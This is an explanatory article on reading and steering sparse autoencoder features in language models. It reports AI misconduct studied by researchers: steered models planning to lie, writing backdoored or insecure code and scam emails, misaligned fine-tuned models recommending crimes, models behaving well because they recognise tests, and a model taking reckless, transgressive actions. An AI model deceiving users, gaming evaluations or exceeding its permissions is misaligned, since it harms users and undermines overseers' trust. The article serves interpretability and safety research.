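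A label that names a topic also doesn't tell a reader which direction the effect of steering will take. Turning up the gender bias feature, which fires on discussions of gender bias, raised the model's bias score, though a reader might expect it to make the model more careful. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, which the benchmark counted as bias.

Some of the broad effects were useful. Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories, including by 17% for age, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. Raising a feature for neutrality had a similar effect but may have slightly reduced accuracy.

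The researchers concluded that there is "no inherent reason" for the contexts that activate a feature to match its effect on the output. Some of the side effects may have a less pessimistic explanation. Views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in political writing, so a model that had learned this association might shift on both subjects when pushed on one, whether by steering or by written instructions. Anthropic's preliminary experiments fit this explanation, because instructions affected unrelated answers about as much as steering did. The researchers also applied steering to the user's question as well as the answer, so part of the effect could come from the model processing the question differently.

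*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports similar side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. When researchers used features to make the model refuse harmful requests, it also refused more safe requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a test question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Steering had therefore disturbed abilities unrelated to the features' labels.

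### AxBench and simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark introduced in 2025, compares steering with other ways of getting a model to bring up a concept. The model receives an ordinary request while researchers steer it towards an unrelated concept, such as baseball. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

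$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{request}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that mentions baseball fluently but ignores the request scores nothing, and so does a good answer that never mentions baseball. Marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, list the benchmark's original results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B beside their own:

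| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering method trained with weak supervision) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, rerun with the best features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

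In the original results, asking the model to mention the concept scored more than five times as high as steering with a feature. This comparison matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering with the difference of average activations is a closer comparison because it also uses a single direction. This method needs labelled examples, but it too scored higher than SAE features, clearly at layer 20 and narrowly at layer 31.

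Each concept in the benchmark was a feature's automatic label on Neuronpedia, based on that feature's example texts. This matters for judging dashboards because a low score could mean that the direction steers badly, that the feature detects the concept without producing it, or that the label was wrong. The benchmark's average doesn't separate these explanations.

### Features that detect and features that produce

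Arad and colleagues argue that researchers had been picking the wrong features. They distinguish *input features*, which mainly reflect the words the model is reading, from *output features*, which mainly influence the words it writes. To tell them apart, they compare each feature's behaviour with the 20 tokens its logit weights promote most. They credit Bloom and Lin (2024) with suggesting this way of reading SAE features.

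The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 promoted tokens. A feature that fires on "primary" and also promotes "primary" scores high. For the *output score*, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They then look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens and probability *p*, the score is the increase in

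$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

compared with the unsteered model. This takes a single run for each feature and no examples of the concept.

They scored 100 randomly chosen features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, and features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored high on both.

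A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, fires on "primary", and its five most promoted tokens are all versions of that word. Steering with it at low and medium strengths didn't produce the concept. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22, by contrast, promotes versions of "hair", but none of its strongest activations fall on those tokens. Steering with it at the right strength produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. A reader who looked only at the coloured tokens in its examples could easily miss what it does, much as with the feature for female pronouns that EleutherAI described.

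Keeping only features with high output scores raised the number of promoted tokens per steered text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding features at random made no significant difference. However, this test counts the same promoted tokens that define the output score, so some improvement was expected. AxBench is more independent because its judge checks for the labelled concept.

On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it from the benchmark's original SAE scores. Compared with their own rerun, the gains are about 86% and 21%. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover the full set. Filtering shows that some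 features steer well, but it doesn't provide a good feature for every concept.

Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, yet the bridge feature, which comes from the middle of Sonnet, had a dramatic effect. The results don't directly conflict, because Sonnet is a different model. The output score is also computed from only one token after one opening phrase, so it could miss a feature whose influence builds up over a whole answer.

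### What logit weights leave out

The "primary" feature shows that a feature's list of promoted tokens can fail to match what the feature makes the model write. Bricken and colleagues listed three weaknesses of logit weights, and simple numbers show how much these can matter, even in a one-layer model.

A token with a weight of 0.05 can top the list, but if the feature's activation is 2, the token's odds rise by only about 10%.

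Suppose instead that other features give a token a probability of one in a million. A feature that multiplies the token's odds by 7.4, a large effect, raises its probability to about seven in a million, so the model still almost never writes the token.

The normalisation step divides by the size of the activations, which varies from token to token, but logit weights are calculated as if that size were fixed. If the activations are twice as large as usual wherever the feature fires, the feature's direct effect on the scores is about half the effect calculated from the weights.

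In a deeper model, skipping the later layers is a more serious problem. For a small change in the feature, the effect on the scores is approximately

$$W_U\,J\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where the matrix *J* describes how a change at the feature's layer alters the activations at the end of the model. Logit weights leave *J* out, which amounts to assuming that the later layers pass the direction along unchanged. That is reasonable near the end of the model and much less so near the beginning. Attribution does include the later layers, because it uses a gradient calculated through them, but its result applies to one particular text.

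Later layers can also turn a promoted word into the words that usually follow it. Arad and colleagues found this among the few features with high scores on both measures. One feature promotes "contact" most, but steering with it made the model write "lenses". Another promotes "missions" most but produced "statement", and the words it produced were lower down its list of 20 promoted tokens. Such a list is therefore still a useful clue to the subject, though its top token may never appear in the steered text.

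### Writing labels from outputs

If example texts describe what a feature detects and promoted tokens hint at what it produces, a label could draw on both. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels based on three sources: the usual example texts, the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights, and the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random passages. The third source takes the later layers into account.

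The researchers tested each label in two ways. To test whether it described what the feature detects, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right and five that should not. The label passed if the first group produced higher activations on average. To test whether it described what the feature produces, they steered the model with the feature and, separately, with two other random features. A judge model saw the label and the three sets of text and had to pick the set that matched, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the steering strengths so that each feature changed the model's predictions by a similar amount.

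Labels from example texts did better on the detection test, and labels from outputs did better on the steering test, often by wide margins, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. The pattern held for SAE features in three models and for ordinary neurons in a fourth. In nearly every case, combining all three sources did better on both tests than any single source. Logit weights predicted the effects of steering worst in the early layers and better towards the end of the model, as expected if they leave out the effects of later layers.

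The researchers also compared two labels for each of 100 features in Gemma 2 2B, one from example texts and one from logit weights. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the label from logit weights named a broader concept, and for another 23 the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Since the researchers included only labels that had passed both tests, this sample probably overstates how often the two kinds of label agree.

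A label based on both the text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes can be more informative than one based on either alone. For example, one feature fires mainly on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war, which suggests that it represents expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A dashboard already shows both kinds of evidence, but an automatic label based only on the activating examples would miss the connection to war.

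Logit weights can also help with features that have no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 features that Neuronpedia lists as dead, using the tokens associated with each feature's output. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those elsewhere in the model. In most successful cases, the prompt was just one of those tokens after the start-of-text marker. A dashboard may therefore be empty because the sample of text was too narrow. The method is less promising for features that are hard to express in words, such as those that track a token's position.

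### Better labels or better features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to AxBench with labels written by people. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each feature, they took the posts in which the feature fired on a large enough share of the tokens and looked for the tag that best matched those posts. Their matching score combines specificity and sensitivity, and penalises a feature most for firing on posts without the tag. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best-matched features.

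For several of the Stack Exchange sites, these features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though below prompting. Part of the gain may come from Jørgensen and Hansen choosing a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. They also kept only tags with at least 50 posts, which favours popular subjects.

Their method originally used Arad and colleagues' output score to remove features that detect a subject without making the model produce it, but leaving that step out made little difference. This was surprising, because Arad and colleagues had concluded that a feature's activations do little to predict whether it will steer well. The two studies may have measured different things. Arad and colleagues' input score is high for a feature tied to a single word, such as "primary". Jørgensen and Hansen counted a feature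 as present only if it fired on more than 5% of a post's tokens, which would exclude most such features. A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball may be more likely to make the model discuss baseball than one that fires only on the word "baseball".

The features Jørgensen and Hansen's method had selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones when they used the original Neuronpedia labels, so better labels were not the whole explanation. They also found that the judge model gave some answers no points for the concept even though they fully matched the label, so the benchmark may understate how well some labels predict steering. They describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes little sense in a product but is useful for checking whether a label is right.

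Steering with single features may be part of the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering towards it. It proposes adding related features that probably result from feature splitting. If an SAE has divided a concept among several features, clamping one of them changes only part of the concept. This fits Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that they needed extreme values because they were changing one feature at a time.

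## Safety-relevant features: what was found and what it shows

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features related to ways AI systems could cause harm. The main text of their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet discusses about twenty, for subjects such as insecure code, flattery, lying and biological weapons. The evidence for these is usually a few of the feature's top 20 passages and, in about half the cases, a steering experiment. The appendix lists about 90 features, with one-line descriptions written mostly by a Claude model.

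### Unsafe code and backdoors

The unsafe code feature, which the team found with the classifier described earlier, fires on code with security holes and on prose about them. When the team clamped the feature at five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a C program with two flaws.

The program set aside memory for a string based on its length from strlen, which doesn't count the zero byte that marks the end of the string. It then copied the string with strcpy, which does copy that byte. The word "hello", for example, would get five bytes of memory but need six. Writing past the end of a block of memory is called a buffer overflow, and attackers can sometimes exploit it. The program also never released the memory. Without clamping, the model made neither mistake.

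This is good evidence that the feature affects how the model writes code, because the overflow is a realistic bug rather than just a remark about security. The feature might still represent careless programming more generally, since failing to release memory usually wastes it without giving an attacker access.

Clamping the backdoor feature made the model write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input through it. The code had helpful comments and variable names such as "socket_backdoor", which someone planting a real backdoor would avoid.

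### Bias, flattery and fraud

| Feature | Strongest examples | Effect of clamping it high |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Remarks on how many nurses, teachers or dental hygienists are women | The model continued "I asked the nurse a question, and" with female pronouns and a comment on the history of nursing |
| Hatred and slurs | Left out of the main paper as offensive | At 20 times the maximum, racist abuse alternated with attacks on the model itself |
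| Sycophantic praise | Dialogue flattering rulers and masters, including the Emperor Nero | At five times the maximum, the model lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Scam emails | Requests for help moving millions of dollars, and forum jokes in the same style | The model wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |

The dictionary divides flattery into more specific features than the word "sycophancy" suggests. A separate feature fires on sarcastic praise, such as telling someone that their brain is so big it sticks out of their ears. Sarcastic and sincere compliments can be worded almost identically, so the model must be using context to tell them apart.

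Templeton and colleagues found the result of clamping the hatred feature unnerving, partly because the model's self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". A simpler possibility is that the feature could have produced both the racist abuse and the self-criticism, since calling oneself a "deplorable bot" that should be eliminated is also hateful language. The team stressed that clamping had forced the model to do something it was trained to resist, and that the result did not mean it would write racist abuse in normal use.

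A feature for harmful subjects can also help a model behave well. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, Sonnet began its answer "I cannot". The team used attribution to find which features contributed most to "cannot", and the top one was a general harm feature, which fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Removing this feature because its examples are unpleasant might make the model less likely to refuse.

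### What the label "treacherous turns" permits

In AI safety, a *treacherous turn* is the moment when an AI system that has behaved well while it was weak turns against people because it has become strong enough to do so. Templeton and colleagues used this name for one of Sonnet's features. None of the five passages they printed for it is about an AI:

- a company that changes its behaviour once it has completed a takeover
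- online services that bring in advertising after they come to dominate a market
- a similar complaint about a service that had relied on free labour
- a prosecutor who need not keep a promise after the defendant confesses
- a woman who might abandon her partner as soon as things go her way

The appendix describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", which fits the passages better. A reader can predict from these passages that the feature will fire when someone drops a pretence after gaining an advantage. An AI's treacherous turn would be one case of this, so the feature may well fire on stories about it, but the printed examples don't test that. A fair test would use matching stories about a company, a person and an AI, each written with and without a betrayal. Even if the feature fired on the AI's betrayal, this would show only that the model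 represents this kind of plot.

Other labels have the same problem. The main paper labels one feature "Developing biological weapons", but the appendix labels it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". The passages printed for this feature include warnings that biological agents are hard to detect, like those a public health agency might publish. The appendix also has a group headed "Situational awareness", which in AI safety usually means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Its features are for spying on someone, suddenly feeling uneasy and understanding a double meaning.

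The evidence for the secrecy feature is stronger. Its examples range from covert military operations to an anonymous donation to a synagogue. When the feature was set to five times its maximum, the model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret, writing the plan in a scratchpad where it reasons before answering. Many of the examples involve discretion rather than dishonesty, so a reader could have expected the model to be reluctant to share information, but not necessarily to lie.

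### Asking the model to forget a word

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that might explain an untrue answer Sonnet gave without steering. They told it a word and asked it to forget the word, and it replied that it had. A language model can't forget a word this way, because the word remains in the conversation, which the model processes again for each reply.

The team looked at the features active just before the model's final answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Its strongest examples include a man in "a terrible quandary", someone who says "I am so torn" and a customer undecided about a contract with an arbitration clause. When they clamped the feature at twice its maximum before the final answer, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

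The feature was active before an untrue answer, and increasing it led to a true one. This doesn't establish that the model was torn between honesty and obedience, or that steering resolved the conflict in favor of honesty. The feature may have been active because the request itself posed a dilemma, just as it is active on dilemmas in novels. The untrue answer may not be much of a lie either, since a person asked to "forget I said that" will often say "forgotten" out of politeness.

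Comparisons with unrelated features would make the result more convincing. If clamping a feature for cookery also made the model reveal the word, the cause might simply be that steering disrupts its usual reply. The honesty feature can't serve as this comparison, because anyone would expect it to have that effect. A more convincing test would also use many different requests that models can't fulfil and measure how often each feature changes the answer.

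### Features active when the model is asked about itself

Sonnet's developers trained it to hold conversations laid out as turns between a human and an assistant. Several features fire on this layout, even though the SAE's training text contained no such conversations. The examples for these features come from interviews, game scripts and exchanges with voice assistants, including one where someone asks Alexa whether it loves them. Templeton and colleagues suspected that one of the features, which represents dialogue and the idea of an assistant, was important to the character Sonnet plays. When they clamped it to minus two times its maximum activation, the model stopped answering as an assistant and replied more like a person.

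The researchers then asked the model a series of questions about itself and listed the most active features. To exclude features that respond to questions in general or to the conversation format, they removed any that were also active on a question about the weather in the same format. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, moral agency, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits.

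The team concluded that the model's representation of its assistant character draws on common ideas about AI and is "heavily anthropomorphized". They warned that features for dangerous AI and consciousness don't show that the model has malicious goals or is conscious. The model could use a feature for emotions to say that it has none, or a feature for harmful AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

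The weather question is a useful but weak comparison, because a question about Sonnet differs from it in being about AI as well as about Sonnet. A closer comparison would be a question about a different AI, such as whether Alexa is conscious or what HAL 9000 wanted. If the same features fired, they would represent AI as a topic, and the experiment would reveal little about how the model represents itself. The result about the assistant feature is better supported because it includes an intervention, though it comes from a few sample answers.

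### From representing deception to deceiving

Representing deception is different from being able to deceive well, and both are different from actually deceiving. The printed passages are evidence only that Sonnet represents deception. This is unsurprising, since Sonnet learned from text that often describes betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and it needs such concepts to summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a scam.

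Steering provides some evidence of what the model can do. The scam email shows that the model could still write such emails after safety training, and the scratchpad shows that it could produce a plan to lie. Neither result shows how often the model would do these things without steering. To find out whether it deceives people in practice, researchers need to observe it in normal use and have an independent way to tell when an answer is deceptive.

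Templeton and colleagues made much the same distinction, and wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They did not think the mere existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and considered it more important to study when the features activate.

Even a good deception feature would produce many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose it fires during 90% of a model's lies and 2% of its honest answers, such as explanations of how frauds work. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, then in 100,000 answers the feature would flag 90 of the 100 lies and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 4% of the flagged answers would be lies. A flag would therefore be poor evidence that any particular answer is a lie, but a reviewer could find most of the lies by reading about 2,100 answers instead of 100,000.

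### The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

A year after the Sonnet study, OpenAI researchers used features to investigate a problem they had already observed in a model's behaviour. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time, using code and wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

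They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of GPT-4o's base model. It keeps only the 64 strongest features on each token, instead of penalising large activations as Sonnet's SAEs did. To find what fine-tuning had changed, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and calculated

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i(\text{fine-tuned}) - \bar f_i(\text{original}),$$

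where the bar means an average over tokens. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models and numbered each feature by its position in the resulting ranking.

Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering away from these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Choosing only the feature whose activation had risen most would have missed the most effective one, feature 10.

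The team read the feature's examples only after this selection. In web text, the passages that activate it most strongly include airmen's jokes about shelling mansions, a mock history of Texas that praises slavery and a news report on awards for sexist remarks. In chat data, it activates on requests for offensive jokes and on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One was an instruction to play a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law. The tokens the feature promotes most include "killing", "executions" and "assault", along with unrelated ones such as "allot".

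Wang and colleagues called this the "toxic persona" feature. The web passages alone would suggest a label more like "callous or offensive remarks". The idea of a persona comes mainly from the jailbreaks and from the steered answers, which read like those of a comically evil character. The token colouring helps less than usual, because the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly often aren't the ones that make a passage offensive. The feature seems to track a quality of the whole passage.

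The team selected all ten features because they produce misalignment, so that effect can't confirm any one feature's label. Differences between their effects are more informative. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. The ten include several sarcasm features, and the passages that most strongly activate a second one include a mock exercise class that tells readers to fall on their necks.

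These labels suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. A model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, including some that would give bad car advice. Strengthening one of these characters makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more likely, so training tends to strengthen it, along with the character's other habits. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, provide some separate evidence. After training that rewarded wrong answers, a version of o3-mini sometimes referred in its reasoning to a "bad boy" persona.

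The feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than a test on new models would be, because the team had used some of the same models to find the feature. Stronger evidence came from training models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and when 75% were bad for code. In both cases, the feature's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment.

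The toxic persona feature also helped to separate two problems that had looked alike. Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers also gave misaligned responses, but mostly when they had become incoherent, and the feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different effect.

The team described their study as a fairly easy test of the method, because they knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, had prompts that produced it and compared models before and after a short period of training. In one check, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading that list might have noticed them, but the team needed the misalignment tests to identify which features mattered.

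Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its weights. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. The weakened identity features fit Templeton and colleagues' observation that Sonnet lost its assistant character when they suppressed a single feature. Steering with individual features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers.

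Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that the personas come from the original training text, although the model's ability to represent villains also lets it write or discuss such stories.

### Features read as awareness of being tested

Developers often test a model with invented scenarios where it could misbehave. If it behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results may be a poor guide to how it will act in real use. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, which researchers call verbalised *evaluation awareness*. Researchers can use features to look for the same recognition when the model doesn't write about it.

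Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's testing published in September 2025, describes such a search. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They compared an early version with the final one and ranked features by how much their average activation had risen on each set of test scenarios. They singled out four:

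| Label | Examples and promoted tokens | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms; promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" | 1st, on invented temptations and on research sabotage |
| Machine-generated text | Boilerplate and nonsense; promotes "lorem", from the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" | 1st, on blackmail |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety and the forum LessWrong; promotes "AI" and "Reddit" | 2nd, on blackmail |
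| Fictional content and entities | Promotes "fictional" | 7th, on blackmail |

The researchers inferred evaluation awareness from the combination of these labels, although none of them refers to a test. They did so because a model that recognises a contrived scenario might well represent it as fake, machine-written, fictional or typical of AI safety research. The top-ten lists also contain features for colons in data files, fragments of words and Japanese characters, and the feature that rose most on the financial crime scenarios was for sexual role-play. People chose the four interesting features from these lists and wrote their labels by hand.

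The comparisons make this choice more credible. On ordinary documents, features changed very little during post-training. On random chat questions, the changes mostly concerned the layout of the conversation. For the main set of invented temptations (Anthropic calls them honeypots), the researchers measured activations only on the prompt, so the features could not simply reflect the model's own remark that it was being tested. However, the honeypots closely resembled training scenarios, so the model may have learned to recognise that style.

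To find out whether these representations affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from them. They tested the four features, six others related to subjects such as fantasy, simulations and tests from God, and four directions obtained by subtracting activations on pairs of prompts. In one pair, one prompt described a scenario as fictional and the other described it as real.

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it suspected a test in more than 80% of the 100 honeypots, and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these remarks. Steering away from some of them also made the model misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. Steering away from ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and never led to misbehaviour, so general disruption from steering doesn't fully explain the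 result.

The effect was smaller or absent in other tests. On 50 research sabotage scenarios, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent (one or a few cases). On financial crime scenarios it stayed at zero. Without any steering, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour.

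Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the clearest effects. In longer simulated conversations, it led the model to train a system on private user data marked "DO NOT USE", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the directions it tested mixed evaluation awareness with ethics, because the features' examples did not suggest it. This is less certain for this feature, which promotes the tokens "fraud" and "suspicious". The scenarios contain falsified records and secret payments, so the feature may partly represent dishonesty in the scenario rather than signs of a test. Suppressing it could then make the model less wary of wrongdoing. This explanation applies less well to the direction for fictional scenarios, though suppressing that direction also increased several kinds of misbehaviour.

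The researchers also checked whether the activations of the four features predicted misbehaviour without steering. They collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, ten for each honeypot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activations predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so the features account for little of the variation in what the model did.

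### Feature analyses in later system cards

Anthropic kept using features when it tested later models. According to the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, researchers found isolated cases in which the model deceived by leaving out concerning information, and they investigated these cases by monitoring the model's features. The card also discusses the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents the two in similar ways, a deception feature may fire when the model plays a villain at a user's request, even though nobody is misled.

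Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes SAE features as one of several "practical tools" for investigating behaviour. Researchers again suppressed representations of evaluation awareness, this time across a wider range of tests that included deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. They also examined emotion-related features during "answer thrashing", when the model's reasoning alternates between two answers. As with Sonnet's features for dilemmas, these activations could represent the kind of situation that would distress a person, and they don't show that the model feels distress.

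The work on Claude Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, chose features for their estimated effect on the output, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 ranking could include features that changed during training but had no effect on the output. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers picked out features by attribution, as Templeton and colleagues had for the Kobe Bryant question. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

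Anthropic also used features to choose which records of the model's training to review. *Section 4b* of the same notes describes an automated system that regularly sampled records from post-training and monitored features for deception, distress, evaluation awareness and *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task. Even an imperfect feature label can be useful here, because reviewers can read the record and see what happened.

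Claims about what a model is aware of rely more heavily on a feature's label. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". If a feature for wrongdoing fired during such an action, that would be evidence that the model represents the action as wrong, but it would not show that this representation influenced the decision or that the model had anything like human guilt.

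Evaluation awareness has become harder to judge from what models write. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic noted that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *Claude Opus 4.6*, predicted that future Opus models would get better at recognising tests and mention being tested less often. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from a different line of models, reports that the model's internal representations also largely distinguish tests from real use, but that it mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The effects of evaluation awareness on Sonnet 5's behaviour appear modest so far.

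## What displays of the strongest activations hide

Most of the labels in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, including "treacherous turns", are based on a few passages from the feature's top 20. These passages can mislead a reader even though they are easy to read and usually have something obvious in common. A feature's strongest activations may be unlike its ordinary ones, and a different collection of text may produce different top examples. The display also omits every passage on which the feature should have fired but didn't, and people sometimes find patterns in passages that have none.

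### How unusual the strongest activations are

An invented example shows how far the top of the range can be from the rest. Suppose a feature fires 100,000 times in a sample of text, and its activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Weak activations are then the most common, and the share of activations above any strength *t* is *e*<sup>−t</sup>. The strongest activation should be near the point where this share leaves only one of the 100,000:

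$$100{,}000\,e^{-t}=1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\ln 100{,}000\approx 11.5$$

The feature's median activation is 0.69, or 6% of its maximum. Only 0.3% of the activations are above half the maximum, and they account for about 2% of the feature's total activation. The top 20 examples would all have activations above about 8.5.

Searching more text makes the top examples even less typical. With ten million activations, the maximum would rise to about 16, and only 0.03% of the activations would fall in the upper half of the scale.

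Sampling from activation intervals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both used intervals of equal width. The table divides the invented feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals, as Bricken et al. did, and adds a made-up figure for how often the label fits.

| Intervals, from the weakest | Strength | Share of activations | Share of total activation | Label fits (assumed) |
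|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.0 | 65% | 28% | 20% |
| 2–3 | 1.0 to 3.1 | 31% | 54% | 60% |
| 4–6 | 3.1 to 6.3 | 4% | 17% | 90% |
| 7–11 | above 6.3 | 0.2% | 1% | 100% |

The label fits 35% of the feature's activations, or 54% when activations are weighted by strength. But it fits about 83% of the examples on a page that shows the same number from each interval, because nearly half of those examples come from the top five intervals, which contain only 0.2% of the activations.

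The simplest remedy is to print each interval's share of the activations beside its examples, using the counts already in the histogram. Another is to sample examples in proportion to their strength, so that an activation of 2 is twice as likely to appear as an activation of 1. Half of the invented feature's examples would then be weaker than 1.7, which is 15% of its maximum.

Some real features have histograms with a different shape. The histogram for the PLOS journal abbreviations feature has two humps, and the abbreviations make up the larger one. The top examples are a better guide to such a feature because they belong to a large, distinct group of activations rather than a thin tail. Readers can check for this by looking at the histogram before the examples.

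### The dispute over weak activations

The Golden Gate Bridge feature became the test case for this problem. When Claude 3 Opus graded the feature's activations, the strongest were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

Soon after the paper appeared in 2024, a critic pointed out that a typical activation of the feature is irrelevant to the bridge by these grades. The critic accepted that the feature represents the bridge at very high activations, but compared the label to naming water after its ability to drown people. The steering demonstration had the same bias, because it clamped the feature at ten times its maximum instead of at the low strengths where it usually fires. The critic also objected that equal-width intervals make it hard to see how few cases fall in the top ones, and proposed printing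 the percentage in each interval.

Templeton and colleagues had reported the drop in specificity themselves and suggested several possible causes:

- The model may use the strength of a feature to represent its confidence that a concept is present.
- The feature may respond weakly to related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- The SAE may separate features imperfectly.
- Features whose directions are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another inside the model.
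- The label may be slightly wrong.

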